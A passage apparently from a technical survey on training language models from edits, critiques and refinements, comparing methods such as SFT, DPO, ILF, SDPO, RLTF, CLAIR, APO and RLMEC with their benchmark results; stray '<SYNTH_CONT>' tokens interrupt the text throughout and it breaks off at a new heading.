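Misra and colleagues tested the predictions for SFT and DPO on two writing tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Llama 3.1 8B was the student, and a frozen Qwen3 32B simulated the user. The articles came from four domains, each with its own style, such as "question answering style" or "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Qwen was given the style and edited to match it. The student was given neither the style nor the domain, so it had to learn to recognise the domain from the article and remember which style went with it.

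Each dataset had two versions. In one, Qwen applied every preference on the list for that domain. In the other, it applied only a few, chosen at random, to imitate a user who makes partial edits. The summarisation datasets had 20,000 examples each and the email datasets 10,000 each. All the drafts came from the untrained student, so it was trained on a stored set of edits rather than on edits collected during training.

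At test time, each trained student wrote 200 texts, and Qwen edited them all thoroughly. The score is the average edit distance divided by the length of the student's text, both counted in words, so lower is better. It can exceed 1 if the edited version is longer than the student's text.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
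|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results agree with the theory. On summaries, training on thorough edits reduced the amount of editing by almost half, while training on partial edits hardly reduced it. The email results show a difference in the same direction, but it is small compared with the variation between runs.

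The kind of edit didn't matter for DPO on emails, as the theory predicts. On summaries, DPO with thorough edits made the student worse than it had been without training, and DPO did better with partial edits. The guarantee gives no reason to expect this. A practical failure may be responsible, because the DPO students tended to repeat themselves until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. Misra and colleagues cut off any text once it had started repeating 200 consecutive characters. They did this for every method, and the figures in the table were measured after this truncation. DPO might have caused the repetition by lowering the probability of both the draft and the edit and shifting it to degenerate text, but this is a guess, since Misra and colleagues didn't track those probabilities.

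Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries. The SFT term raises the probability of the edited text, while the DPO term raises it relative to that of the draft, so the combination may keep both probabilities from falling. This is only a partial remedy, because these students also repeated themselves before the trimming. On emails with partial edits, the combination was no better than leaving the student untrained, while DPO alone reduced the editing needed by about a third. Misra and colleagues suspect the problem was how they chose the weight of the SFT term, which they based on how well each student predicted held-out edits rather than on how much editing its own texts needed.

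The last row of the table is for a system that doesn't choose among the three trained students in advance. It tries each one and increasingly uses whichever needs the least editing. This never gave the best score, but it avoided the worst failures. The methods also ranked much the same when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the editor at test time, so the students had not merely learned patterns specific to Qwen's edits.

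This experiment is limited as evidence about refinement in two ways. Misra and colleagues didn't run the reinforcement-learning variant, citing the difficulty of implementing it, so they have no result for using edit distance as a training signal, as RLfR's edit reward does. The edits to the summaries were also large. The untrained model's score of 0.95 means nearly one changed word for every word in the draft, so the "edited" summaries were closer to complete rewrites.

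### Learning from a critique by rewriting

An edit contains the words that the student should have written, but a critique usually doesn't. Training a student to output "the summary leaves out that they had already broken up" would not improve its summaries. Learning from the critique requires first turning it into a better text or a better set of probabilities.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had a language model do the rewriting. Their method, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), grew out of a report they had written the year before, and Constitutional AI later used a similar recipe with critiques written by a model. They applied it to summaries of Reddit posts:

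1. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarised a post.
2. A paid annotator described the most important shortcoming of the summary.
3. The same model wrote five new versions in response to the criticism.
4. The model judged whether each version had followed the criticism, and the method kept the one with the highest probability of "yes".
5. SFT trained GPT-3 to write that version from the post alone, without the draft or the criticism.

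The model that wrote the better summary had seen the annotator's criticism. The last step trains the student to write the same summary without seeing it, so the criticism is unnecessary later.

With 5,000 training examples, human judges preferred the ILF student's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% after training on summaries the annotators wrote themselves and 27.3% after training on the unimproved drafts. The lead over human-written targets is only about as large as the statistical uncertainty, but any lead is surprising because judges rated the human summaries above the refinements. GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to the refinements than to the human summaries. A student may therefore learn more from a slightly worse target if it is closer to what the student could have written. The same argument applies when comparing refinements with fixed references.

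The annotator's criticism accounted for only part of the improvement. When Scheurer and colleagues asked the model to improve its summary without feedback, judges preferred the result to the draft 59.4% of the time. Adding the annotator's feedback raised this to 63.9%, and selecting one of five such versions raised it to 69.1%. The selected versions addressed the annotator's main complaint 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for versions written without seeing it, so the criticism helped, but the model still often failed to address it.

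Smaller models could hardly use the feedback. In a separate test, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models sentences with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific words. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the smallest about 1%.

### Rescoring the draft

ILF has to generate a new text for every critique. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains on the original draft instead. The student recalculates the probability of each token in its draft, this time with the feedback in its context from the start.

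In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The student's function returns `range(1, n + 1)`, which in Python stops at $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." The method then runs the same model over the same answer with the feedback added to the prompt. Most tokens keep roughly the same probability, because the function still needs a name and a return statement. The large changes are at the end of the range, where "+ 1" is no longer a good continuation.

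Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback in its prompt the self-teacher. At each position $t$ in the draft, they compare its probability for every possible next token $v$ with the student's:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the draft before position $t$. This quantity replaces the advantage in a policy-gradient update. Suppose the student gives "+" a probability of 0.90 after "n", and the self-teacher gives it 0.10. The advantage of "+" is then $\log(0.10/0.90)$, or about −2.2. If the student gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.05 and the self-teacher gives it 0.80, the bracket's advantage is about 2.8. The update makes "+" less likely and the bracket more likely, although the student never wrote the bracket. GRPO would give every token of a failed draft the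 same negative advantage, including the function's name.

Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the self-teacher's probabilities at each position, while holding the self-teacher's probabilities constant, gives the same update. SDPO is therefore a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the student with extra information. The update to each token is proportional to the student's current probability for it. SDPO could in principle raise the probability of 迎 at a position where the student wrote 莹, but if that probability starts near zero, it will at first grow very slowly.

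#### Results against scalar rewards

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, with Qwen3-8B as the student, and used no stronger model. The feedback came from running the code and consisted of error messages, failed tests and the inputs that caused them. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the self-teacher also received that solution. The untrained student solved 27.9% of the problems. GRPO, which learns only from whether the tests passed, raised this to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

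On science questions and tool use, where attempts were graded only as right or wrong, Hübotter and colleagues used successful attempts as the feedback for failed ones. SDPO averaged 70.2% across these tasks and two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO scored higher on biology.

SDPO differs from GRPO in using the feedback and in giving each token its own advantage. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that all tokens in an answer shared one value, as they do in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still better than GRPO, so both differences contributed. They also tried a method close to ILF, in which the self-teacher wrote new solutions and they trained the student on the successful ones with SFT. It solved 42.7% of the problems, barely more than GRPO and six percentage points less than SDPO.

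In one experiment, adding the student's full draft to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the trained student's score from 48.3% to 44.5%. When asked to write its own solution, the self-teacher matched the draft's program output 30% of the time with the draft in its prompt, compared with 10% without it. RLfR relies on a teacher's tendency to follow the draft, which keeps refinements close to it, but here that tendency made the teacher less able to abandon a bad approach.

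The self-teacher normally changes during training because it shares the student's weights. Letting it change freely made training unstable, so SDPO averages its weights over many steps. The best score was 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with the averaged one. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), however, a frozen self-teacher did better than a slowly changing one. When the self-teacher changes, a student trained to sound more confident becomes a more confident self-teacher, which then trains the student to sound even more confident.

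#### How well the gains hold up

Later results are less favourable to SDPO. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench comparison and reported 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. SDPO's score is close to the original, but GRPO's is four points higher, so SDPO's lead is much smaller. On science questions with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, GRPO scored 69.8% and SDPO 66.3%. On hard mathematics, and for models without instruction training, SDPO's performance collapsed during training while GRPO's kept improving. Li and colleagues suggest that a model without instruction training can't make proper use of the feedback in its prompt, so the self-teacher's probabilities don't guide it towards a better answer.

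They also tried letting the student write its own critiques, which is useful when no attempt at a problem has succeeded. Qwen3-8B trained with SDPO on these critiques scored 74.9% on the science questions, about the same as with successful attempts as feedback. Their own method also trains the self-teacher to use critiques better, which improved the scores, but the teacher is then no longer frozen.

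Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed On-Policy Self-Distillation, which is closely related to SDPO but gives the self-teacher a correct worked solution instead of feedback on the draft. It matched GRPO on competition mathematics while generating roughly a tenth as many tokens. But *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested both methods on code, science, tool use and mathematics with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their gains didn't consistently carry over to unseen problems. Most of the improvement came from overfitting and the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. The updates also pointed in a rather different direction from those that would directly increase the reward.

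*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. For example, suppose the student solves a problem by a familiar method 50% of the time and by an unfamiliar one 1% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. The self-teacher uses the familiar method 20% of the time and the unfamiliar one 40% of the time, so it is right 60% of the time, compared with the student's 51%. Because the student almost never tries the unfamiliar method, SDPO's first updates mostly teach it to give up the familiar one, and most of the lost probability goes to wrong answers. With enough training with this teacher, the student would still reach 60%, but its accuracy would fall first. In practice, a student may not reach its teacher's level. In *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved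 Search Agents?* (2026), the self-teacher often did better than the student on search tasks, but the student didn't reliably catch up and began repeating the same search templates whatever the question.

### Critiques from a stronger model

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, returned to an external teacher. In their method, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), the student is Llama 3.1 8B and the critic is the far larger Qwen3-235B. The critic is prompted to analyze the student's answer and write a critique of under 200 words with concrete hints, ending with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The student then tries again with the critique in its context.

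The simplest way to train on this exchange is to reward both attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues found that this usually taught the student to use critiques but did not improve its first attempts, which are the ones that matter when no critic is present. They therefore developed two ways to carry the critique's content over to the first attempt.

The first, self-distillation, resembles ILF with a reward added. If $y_1$ is the second attempt, the update raises or lowers its probability given only the original question, in proportion to

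$$A(y_1) = R(y_1) - \text{average reward of the first attempts}$$

The choice of baseline is important. Suppose all four of the student's first attempts at a puzzle are wrong and, after it reads the critiques, all four second attempts are right. With GRPO, the student learns nothing from the first attempts because they all have the same reward. With RLTF, it would learn nothing from the second attempts either if the baseline were their average reward. When the baseline is the average reward of the first attempts, each corrected answer has an advantage of 1, and the student learns from all four.

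This update has a mismatch because the student wrote the second attempt while reading a critique that it won't have later. The standard correction multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This is impractical for long answers. If every token is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight of a 500-token answer is multiplied by about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and more successful without the correction, despite the resulting bias.

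Their other method, feedback modelling, adds SFT to ordinary reinforcement learning, training the student to predict the critique from the question and its own attempt. This forces the student to represent what is wrong with a bad answer, though it doesn't directly teach the student to write a better one. It also gives the student something to learn from every failure. If the student solves 1% of the problems, a reward-only method needs roughly a hundred attempts to find one success, while the critic comments on all of them.

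| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (mazes) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

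All scores are for first attempts without a critique. The gains are very large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. The simple approach, GRPO on both attempts, failed on every task except one with grids of ones and zeros, where it raised accuracy to 95%. On that task, ordinary GRPO reached 12.5% and the two new methods reached about 98%.

Self-distillation did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict on whether the answer was correct, so the rest of the critique mattered too. But GRPO had no access to the 235-billion-parameter model, and the comparison doesn't include a student trained on that model's own solutions. The comparison therefore shows that critiques from a strong model add something to a reward, but not that writing critiques is a better use of the strong model than answering the questions.

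The published examples suggest that critiques and edits are similar, since these critiques were close to corrections with explanations attached. In one maze, the student said that no path existed, which was the answer ordinary GRPO had become stuck giving for every maze. The critique pointed out a valid move the student had missed, then listed every square on the way to the destination. In a mathematics problem, the student added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly, and the critique gave the correct sum, which was the answer to the problem.

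A logic puzzle is a clearer example. The student had assumed that a character was truthful because he had vouched for someone else. The critique called this circular and recommended testing each assumption for contradictions, without revealing the answer. The student's second attempt has the right answer, but its reasoning mostly states that the statements need careful evaluation, then gives the solution "through process of elimination". The reward depends only on the final answer, so the update would make all of this text more likely, including the parts that didn't help derive the answer.

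### What an edit and a critique demand

| Method | Who gives the feedback | Who produces the correction | What the update trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or DPO on edits | A user or a teacher model | The same user or model | The edited text, plus the draft for DPO |
| RLfR | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | The same model | The draft |
| ILF | A human annotator | A language model, from the annotator's advice | The rewritten text |
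| SDPO | Test results, or the student's own successes | The student, as new probabilities | The draft |
| RLTF, self-distillation | A much larger model | The student, as a second attempt | The second attempt |
| RLTF, feedback modelling | A much larger model | Nobody | The draft for the reward, plus the critique |

An editor has to be able to do the student's task well enough to improve on the draft, but a source of critiques may not need to. A Python interpreter can't repair a program, but it can report a division by zero on line 73. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. On most of these, the self-teacher's own solutions were wrong every time at the start, even with the feedback from a first attempt. Yet on the hardest problems, repeated updates found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for sampling the same number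 of answers from the untrained model. Although the self-teacher couldn't write a correct program, its probabilities were still a useful guide to which parts of a failed one to change. It is harder to say whether a critic weaker than the student can help in open-ended writing, where no test results are available.

A critique is easier for the teacher to produce than an edit, but harder for the student to use. SFT on an edit works for any student that can imitate text, because the edit already contains the correction. A student that receives a critique has to understand it, find the part of the draft it refers to, and work out what should be there instead. In 2023 this took a model with 175 billion parameters. By 2026 an 8-billion-parameter model could do it in RLTF, but SDPO still did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. RLfR doesn't require the student to have this ability,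 but some of the student's drafts must already be good.

The teacher's mistakes also affect each method differently. If an editor introduces an error, SFT trains the student to reproduce it. An incorrect critique affects training only through the student's response to it, and in RLTF a second attempt that the critique made worse can receive a low reward. SDPO lacks this check because it moves the student towards the self-teacher's probabilities whether or not they lead to a correct answer, so it can train the student on the effects of misleading feedback.

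These considerations favour edits for translation. A competent teacher can replace a wrong character more easily than it can explain the error, and the student may be too small a model to make much use of an explanation. They favour critiques for a program that fails a hidden test, because describing the failure takes one line, while repairing it may take an hour.

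## Credit assignment from edits and from preferences

The main theoretical argument for edits is that they make credit assignment easier, meaning it is easier to work out which parts of an output made it better or worse. Two independent answers to a prompt usually differ in hundreds of ways, and a preference label doesn't show which differences mattered. An edit changes only a few things, so whatever made the answer better must be among them.

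*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request for a story whose last sentence is "The devil is in the details". Suppose a model writes *Little Red Riding Hood* and gets the ending wrong, then writes *Hansel and Gretel* and gets it right. A judge will prefer *Hansel and Gretel*. A student trained on this pair learns something about the required ending, but it also learns to prefer one fairy tale to the other. If an editor instead adds the required sentence to the end of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the two versions differ only in their endings, so the student has no other difference to learn from.

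The effect appears in the DPO loss, which depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If two stories are identical up to the last sentence, the log-probabilities of all the earlier tokens cancel, and the update acts only on the ending. If the stories have nothing in common, nothing cancels, and the update raises the probability of every word of *Hansel and Gretel* along with the ending. When an edit is in the middle of a text, the log-probabilities of the tokens before it cancel exactly, but those of the tokens after it cancel only approximately because they follow slightly different text.

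A large enough preference dataset can still teach the student which differences matter. Answers with the wolf will be preferred in some pairs and answers with the witch in others, so the effects of this irrelevant difference roughly average out over thousands of pairs. In that case, edits only reduce the number of pairs needed. But averaging fails when an irrelevant difference tends to accompany the relevant one. If the better answers are usually longer, more pairs will only teach the student more firmly to write long answers.

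Cheng and colleagues built this problem into an artificial task. The student had to write a given number of copies of a letter, such as twelve a's, in upper or lower case. The rejected answers were always in lower case. When the preferred answers were also in lower case, the student learned to count. When they were in capitals, it quickly learned to write capitals but made less progress on counting. In a similar task, the student had to write stories that began and ended with given sentences. Pairs that combined two different stories left the student worse at this than before training, while pairs that kept the same story made it better.

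### Revisions against three other kinds of pair

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the main test of this argument on ordinary prompts. The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and GPT-4-turbo revised the answers. The revision prompt told GPT-4-turbo to "minimally improve" each answer and to copy every part that needed no correction, whereas RLfR's prompt doesn't ask the teacher for small changes. Each revision became the preferred answer in a pair, with the student's draft as the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

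They built three more datasets from the same prompts. In the first, the student wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one. The second used other models' answers and their existing rankings from UltraFeedback. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer without seeing the student's draft, and this answer always counted as the preferred one. After filtering, each dataset had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs.

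They trained the student on each dataset with five losses and tested it on MixEval-Hard, about a thousand difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the student scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version, 17 percentage points below GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the best gain for each dataset on that version and on the August version, which has different questions. The overlap is the number of tokens the two answers share, as a percentage of all tokens that appear in either.

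| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Token overlap | Edit distance in characters | Best gain, June | Best gain, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | The student's draft | 43% | 1,108 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Better of two student answers | The other student answer | 39% | 1,258 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Better of two answers by other models | The other of the two | 18% | 1,203 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
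| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | The student's draft | 24% | 1,607 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

The most informative comparison is between GPT-4-turbo's revisions and its own answers. Both datasets use the same teacher, prompts and student, but differ in whether the teacher saw the student's draft. With the loss that worked best for revisions, the student gained up to 7.65 points from them but got worse at every checkpoint when trained on GPT-4-turbo's own answers. Those answers helped mainly through SFT, which ignores the draft. On the August questions, SFT on GPT-4-turbo's own answers gained 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for SFT on its revisions. The credit-assignment argument predicts this, because SFT doesn't contrast two answers and so gains no advantage from keeping the differences between them small.

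Still, the revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. They differed from the student's drafts by more than a thousand characters on average, and overlapped with them only slightly more than two independent student answers overlapped with each other. For one prompt, the student had to judge how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" was as an example, given a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The student wrote at one point that two of the five were in Paris. GPT-4-turbo corrected the count to three, but also added that three out of five is 60% and praised the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A student trained on this pair gets no information about whether the arithmetic or the praise made the answer better.

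### How secure the gains are

The lead over pairs of the student's own answers is much less certain. It is three points on the June questions, or about 30 questions out of 988, and only 0.6 points on the August questions. The figures in the table also come from the best of 18 checkpoints, one for each pass through the data, chosen by their scores on the test. Averaging over all the checkpoints is fairer. By that measure, with the best loss for each dataset, revisions still lead by a modest 1.3 points on both versions of the benchmark.

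More than half of the net gain on the June questions came from trivia, where the student's score rose from 34% to 49%. Its score on MMLU questions, which test academic knowledge, fell from 44% to 39%. A student is unlikely to learn that many trivia facts from edits of its answers to unrelated prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a change in how it presents an answer.

The order also changes on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the student's answers with a baseline model's. The best student trained on judged pairs of its own answers gained 7.63 points, and the best student trained on revisions gained 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers, and they warn that AlpacaEval's correction for length can fail when a model always writes long answers. That could explain the high score of the student trained with SFT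 on GPT-4-turbo's own answers, since that student began writing nearly 1,900 more characters per answer. It doesn't explain why judged pairs did better than revisions, because answers grew by only 386 characters with judged pairs and by 520 with revisions.

### An anchored loss

The best result for revisions also depended on the choice of loss. With plain DPO, revisions did no better than judged pairs. Training on revisions gained only 0.55 points on the June questions, compared with 4.00 for judged pairs. On the August questions, the gains were about equal, at 5.05 for revisions and 5.20 for judged pairs.

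Razin and colleagues' work on displaced probability suggests that DPO is more likely to lower the probability of both answers when they resemble each other. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that DPO can lose accuracy when the edit distance between the answers is small, and describes a variant called Smaug, which adds a term to keep log-probabilities high in such cases. *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this displacement to noisy pairs whose two answers are about equally likely under the model. So although overlap between the answers makes credit assignment easier, it can also make DPO less reliable.

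The loss that worked best for revisions was APO-zero, one of a family that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratios $g_w$ and $g_l$ in the DPO loss. Each is zero at the start of training, positive if the answer has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely. For one pair, the loss is

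$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

DPO's loss depends only on the difference $r_w - r_l$, whereas APO-zero's loss compares each answer's probability separately with its value before training. DPO therefore pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down with the same gradient weight, $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$. APO-zero gives each answer its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which is largest at $r = 0$ and shrinks as the answer's probability moves away from where it started.

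Suppose that training has made both versions of an answer less likely, with $r_w = -1$ for the revision and $r_l = -4$ for the draft. DPO pushes the revision up and the draft down with the same weight, about 0.05. These pushes cancel on the opening words that the two versions share, so DPO doesn't make those words more likely again. APO-zero pushes the revision up with a weight of 0.20 and the draft down with a weight of only 0.02, so the shared words become more likely and the revision recovers. This recovery isn't guaranteed, because APO-zero would barely push the revision up if it had already fallen to $r_w = -6$.

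Measurements during training agree with this account. On D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down, a loss designed to make both answers less likely, especially the rejected one, for the rest of training. APO-down was the worst loss for training on revisions and made the student worse at every checkpoint. It was the best for training on answers by other models, probably because about 80% of the winners in that dataset came from models weaker than the student. A preference label doesn't show whether the preferred answer is better than what the student already writes, so the developer has to build that into the loss. When a stronger model makes the revisions, the student should usually move towards them. Misra and colleagues' combination of DPO and SFT may have a similar effect.

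Cheng and colleagues nevertheless got good results from edited answers with plain DPO. In their full method, a second copy of the student criticises answers that break an instruction, then searches through chains of revisions until one follows it. This copy is first trained on GPT-4o-mini's judgements and corrections and continues to train alongside the student, so it is not a frozen teacher. Without the revised pairs, the student's score on FollowBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 68.8% to 65.7%, and its strictest score on a similar benchmark, IFEval, fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. Because the revisions came from a close relative of the student, the student probably gave them higher probability than the student in CLAIR gave GPT-4-turbo's revisions, which may have made DPO work better on them.

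### What RLfR's teacher contributes

Lee and colleagues describe RLfR as "delegating credit assignment to a frozen teacher model". Their example of a Korean article about a Netflix series makes this sound plausible. The student's draft called the series "Ongiye Game" and later "Ozone Game", and named its hero "Gintetsu". The teacher changed these to *Squid Game* and Gihun. It left the draft's date of September 9 in place, although the Korean text and the teacher's fixed reference give only the day of the month. Comparing the draft with the refinement shows which words the teacher replaced.

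RLfR gives every token in a draft the same reward, so the student's update contains no information about where the teacher made its edits. "Seoul Dragon City", which the student translated correctly, receives the same reward as "Gintetsu". The KL penalty varies from token to token, but not according to where the teacher edited.

The student can still learn the right name, but only by comparing drafts. Suppose one draft contains "Gihun" and earns a reward of 0.7, another contains "Gintetsu" and earns 0.5, and the batch average is 0.6. The update pushes up every token of the first draft and pushes down every token of the second by the same amount. If the drafts are otherwise identical, the pushes on the shared words roughly cancel, so the update mainly affects the name. But the student samples its drafts independently. If the draft with the right name also opens with the venue, and the other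 opens with the date, the update favours opening with the venue too. This is the same problem as with *Hansel and Gretel*, and RLfR solves it as a preference dataset does, by averaging over many examples.

The teacher does make the averaging easier because a refinement, unlike a fixed reference, can leave a draft's harmless choices alone, so more of the variation in reward comes from real errors. This makes the score for the whole draft more accurate, but the policy-gradient algorithm must still infer which tokens were responsible. Recovering the location of the edits would take no extra work, since the usual method of computing an edit distance also finds which characters to replace.

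### Rewards for individual tokens

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept this information in RLMEC, the method they introduced in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*. They started with the student's wrong solutions to reasoning problems. They gave Claude 2 each wrong solution alongside a correct one, and it found the first mistake and rewrote the solution from there with as few changes as possible. The human-written examples in its prompt each changed only a few tokens. They then trained a reward model to produce such corrections itself.

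A model that has learned to make minimal corrections gives a high probability to the tokens that it would keep and a low probability to those that it would replace. RLMEC uses these probabilities as rewards. If $p_j$ is the reward model's probability for token $j$ of the student's solution, the reward is

$$R_j = \mathrm{clip}(p_j - 0.5,\; a,\; b)$$

where clipping replaces any value below $a$ by $a$ and any value above $b$ by $b$. For wrong solutions, the limits are −0.1 and 0. If the student writes that 5 × 12 is 50, the "50" might have a probability of 0.03 and get a reward of −0.1. The "5 × 12" before it might have a probability of 0.95 and get a reward of 0, so the update leaves it alone. For correct solutions, the limits are 0 and 0.5, and the update reinforces only the tokens that the reward model would keep. SDPO resembles this method in that a model with extra information also rescores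 the tokens of the draft.

RLMEC also trains the student on the corrected solutions with SFT, giving more weight to the tokens that changed. It therefore uses both the location of the edits and the corrected text, and Chen and colleagues tested what each contributes to a student with 13 billion parameters:

| Training | ECQA (common-sense questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 76.12% | 56.63% |
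| SFT on the corrected solutions | 77.85% | 58.56% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning without token rewards | 78.81% | 58.38% |
| The same, with token rewards (full RLMEC) | 79.49% | 58.15% |
| Token rewards without SFT on the corrected solutions | 74.34% | 7.35% |

Rewarding individual tokens added 0.7 points on the common-sense questions and slightly lowered the score in mathematics. Leaving out the corrected solutions almost destroyed the student's ability to do mathematics. Chen and colleagues argue that there are too many possible solutions for the student to find correct ones from token rewards alone. A penalty on "50" makes other tokens more likely without singling out "60". In this experiment, the corrected text helped far more than knowing where the errors were. RLfR uses neither the corrected text nor the error locations in its update, but its students did not collapse, perhaps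 because they started as competent translators whose drafts were mostly right.

### Leaving out the part before the mistake

In a task with many steps, the only useful information about location may be the step where things went wrong. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models on household tasks in a text-based world, on shopping websites and on mathematics problems. After an attempt, the model uses the feedback to diagnose what went wrong and identify the step where the problem began. It then tries again from that step with the diagnosis in its prompt. Shi and colleagues train on the original opening joined to the new continuation, with the diagnosis removed.

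Suppose an attempt has 20 steps and goes wrong at step 13. GRPO would penalise all 20, including the 12 good ones. In R3L, the new attempt shares those 12 steps with the old one, so they don't explain why one attempt did better. R3L therefore gives them zero weight in both attempts and updates the student only on the steps that follow. Shi and colleagues argue that this also makes the updates less noisy. If each step contributed equal, independent noise, leaving out the first 60% of the steps would reduce the variance by 60%.

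The R3L paper measures the effect of removing three parts of the method, using Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the masking made the least difference. The score fell from 92.8% to 91.4% on the household tasks and from 72.1% to 70.6% on GSM8K, and didn't change on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Without the extra weight that R3L gives to successful attempts, the score on the household tasks fell to 88.1%. Without the second attempts, which the masking depends on, the score on GSM8K fell to 56.2%. Ordinary GRPO scored 72.0% on the household tasks and 47.4% on GSM8K.

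Masking has a small effect, perhaps partly because the updates to the shared opening already partly cancel without it. When the first attempt fails and the new one succeeds, their advantages have opposite signs, so they push the opening's probability in opposite directions. R3L triples the weight of successes, so the cancellation is incomplete and a mask still removes the remainder.

Faulty diagnosis is another possible reason. The model locates its own errors without a stronger teacher and may pick the wrong step. If the real mistake came earlier, the mask keeps the update from reaching it. The new attempt beat the original 65% of the time on the household tasks, but only 14% of the time on a set of science tasks. A stronger teacher might locate the errors better and make the masking more useful.

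### Token-level credit without edits

An ordinary reward model that scores whole answers can also provide information about individual tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DATC, which estimates how the score would change if the student became slightly more likely to write each token. It then redistributes the answer's advantage across its tokens while keeping the average the same. In a good answer, the tokens that seem to raise the score get more of the credit, and in a bad answer, the tokens that seem to lower it get more of the blame. DATC did better than GRPO on all four evaluation metrics, for both Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and from both less and more heavily trained starting points. Preference labels don't mark individual tokens, but a reward model trained on many such labels apparently contains some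 information about them.

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) bring back the critic that REINFORCE++ and GRPO had dropped. A sudden fall in the critic's predicted reward marks a likely mistake. To make the predictions more accurate, they also give the critic the student's other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards. The student improved faster when trained with these predictions than with rewards for whole attempts.

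Such a critic could in principle also take a teacher's text as input, but Manvi and colleagues show that information about the attempt's later tokens biases the update. In the extreme case, a critic given the result predicts it perfectly from the start, so no token changes its prediction and the student learns nothing. The critic can safely be given a fixed reference, which the teacher wrote without seeing the attempt, but not a refinement of the same attempt, which the teacher wrote after reading all of it. To combine the two methods, a developer would have to give the critic refinements of the student's other drafts.

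## Whether the student's drafts must be fresh

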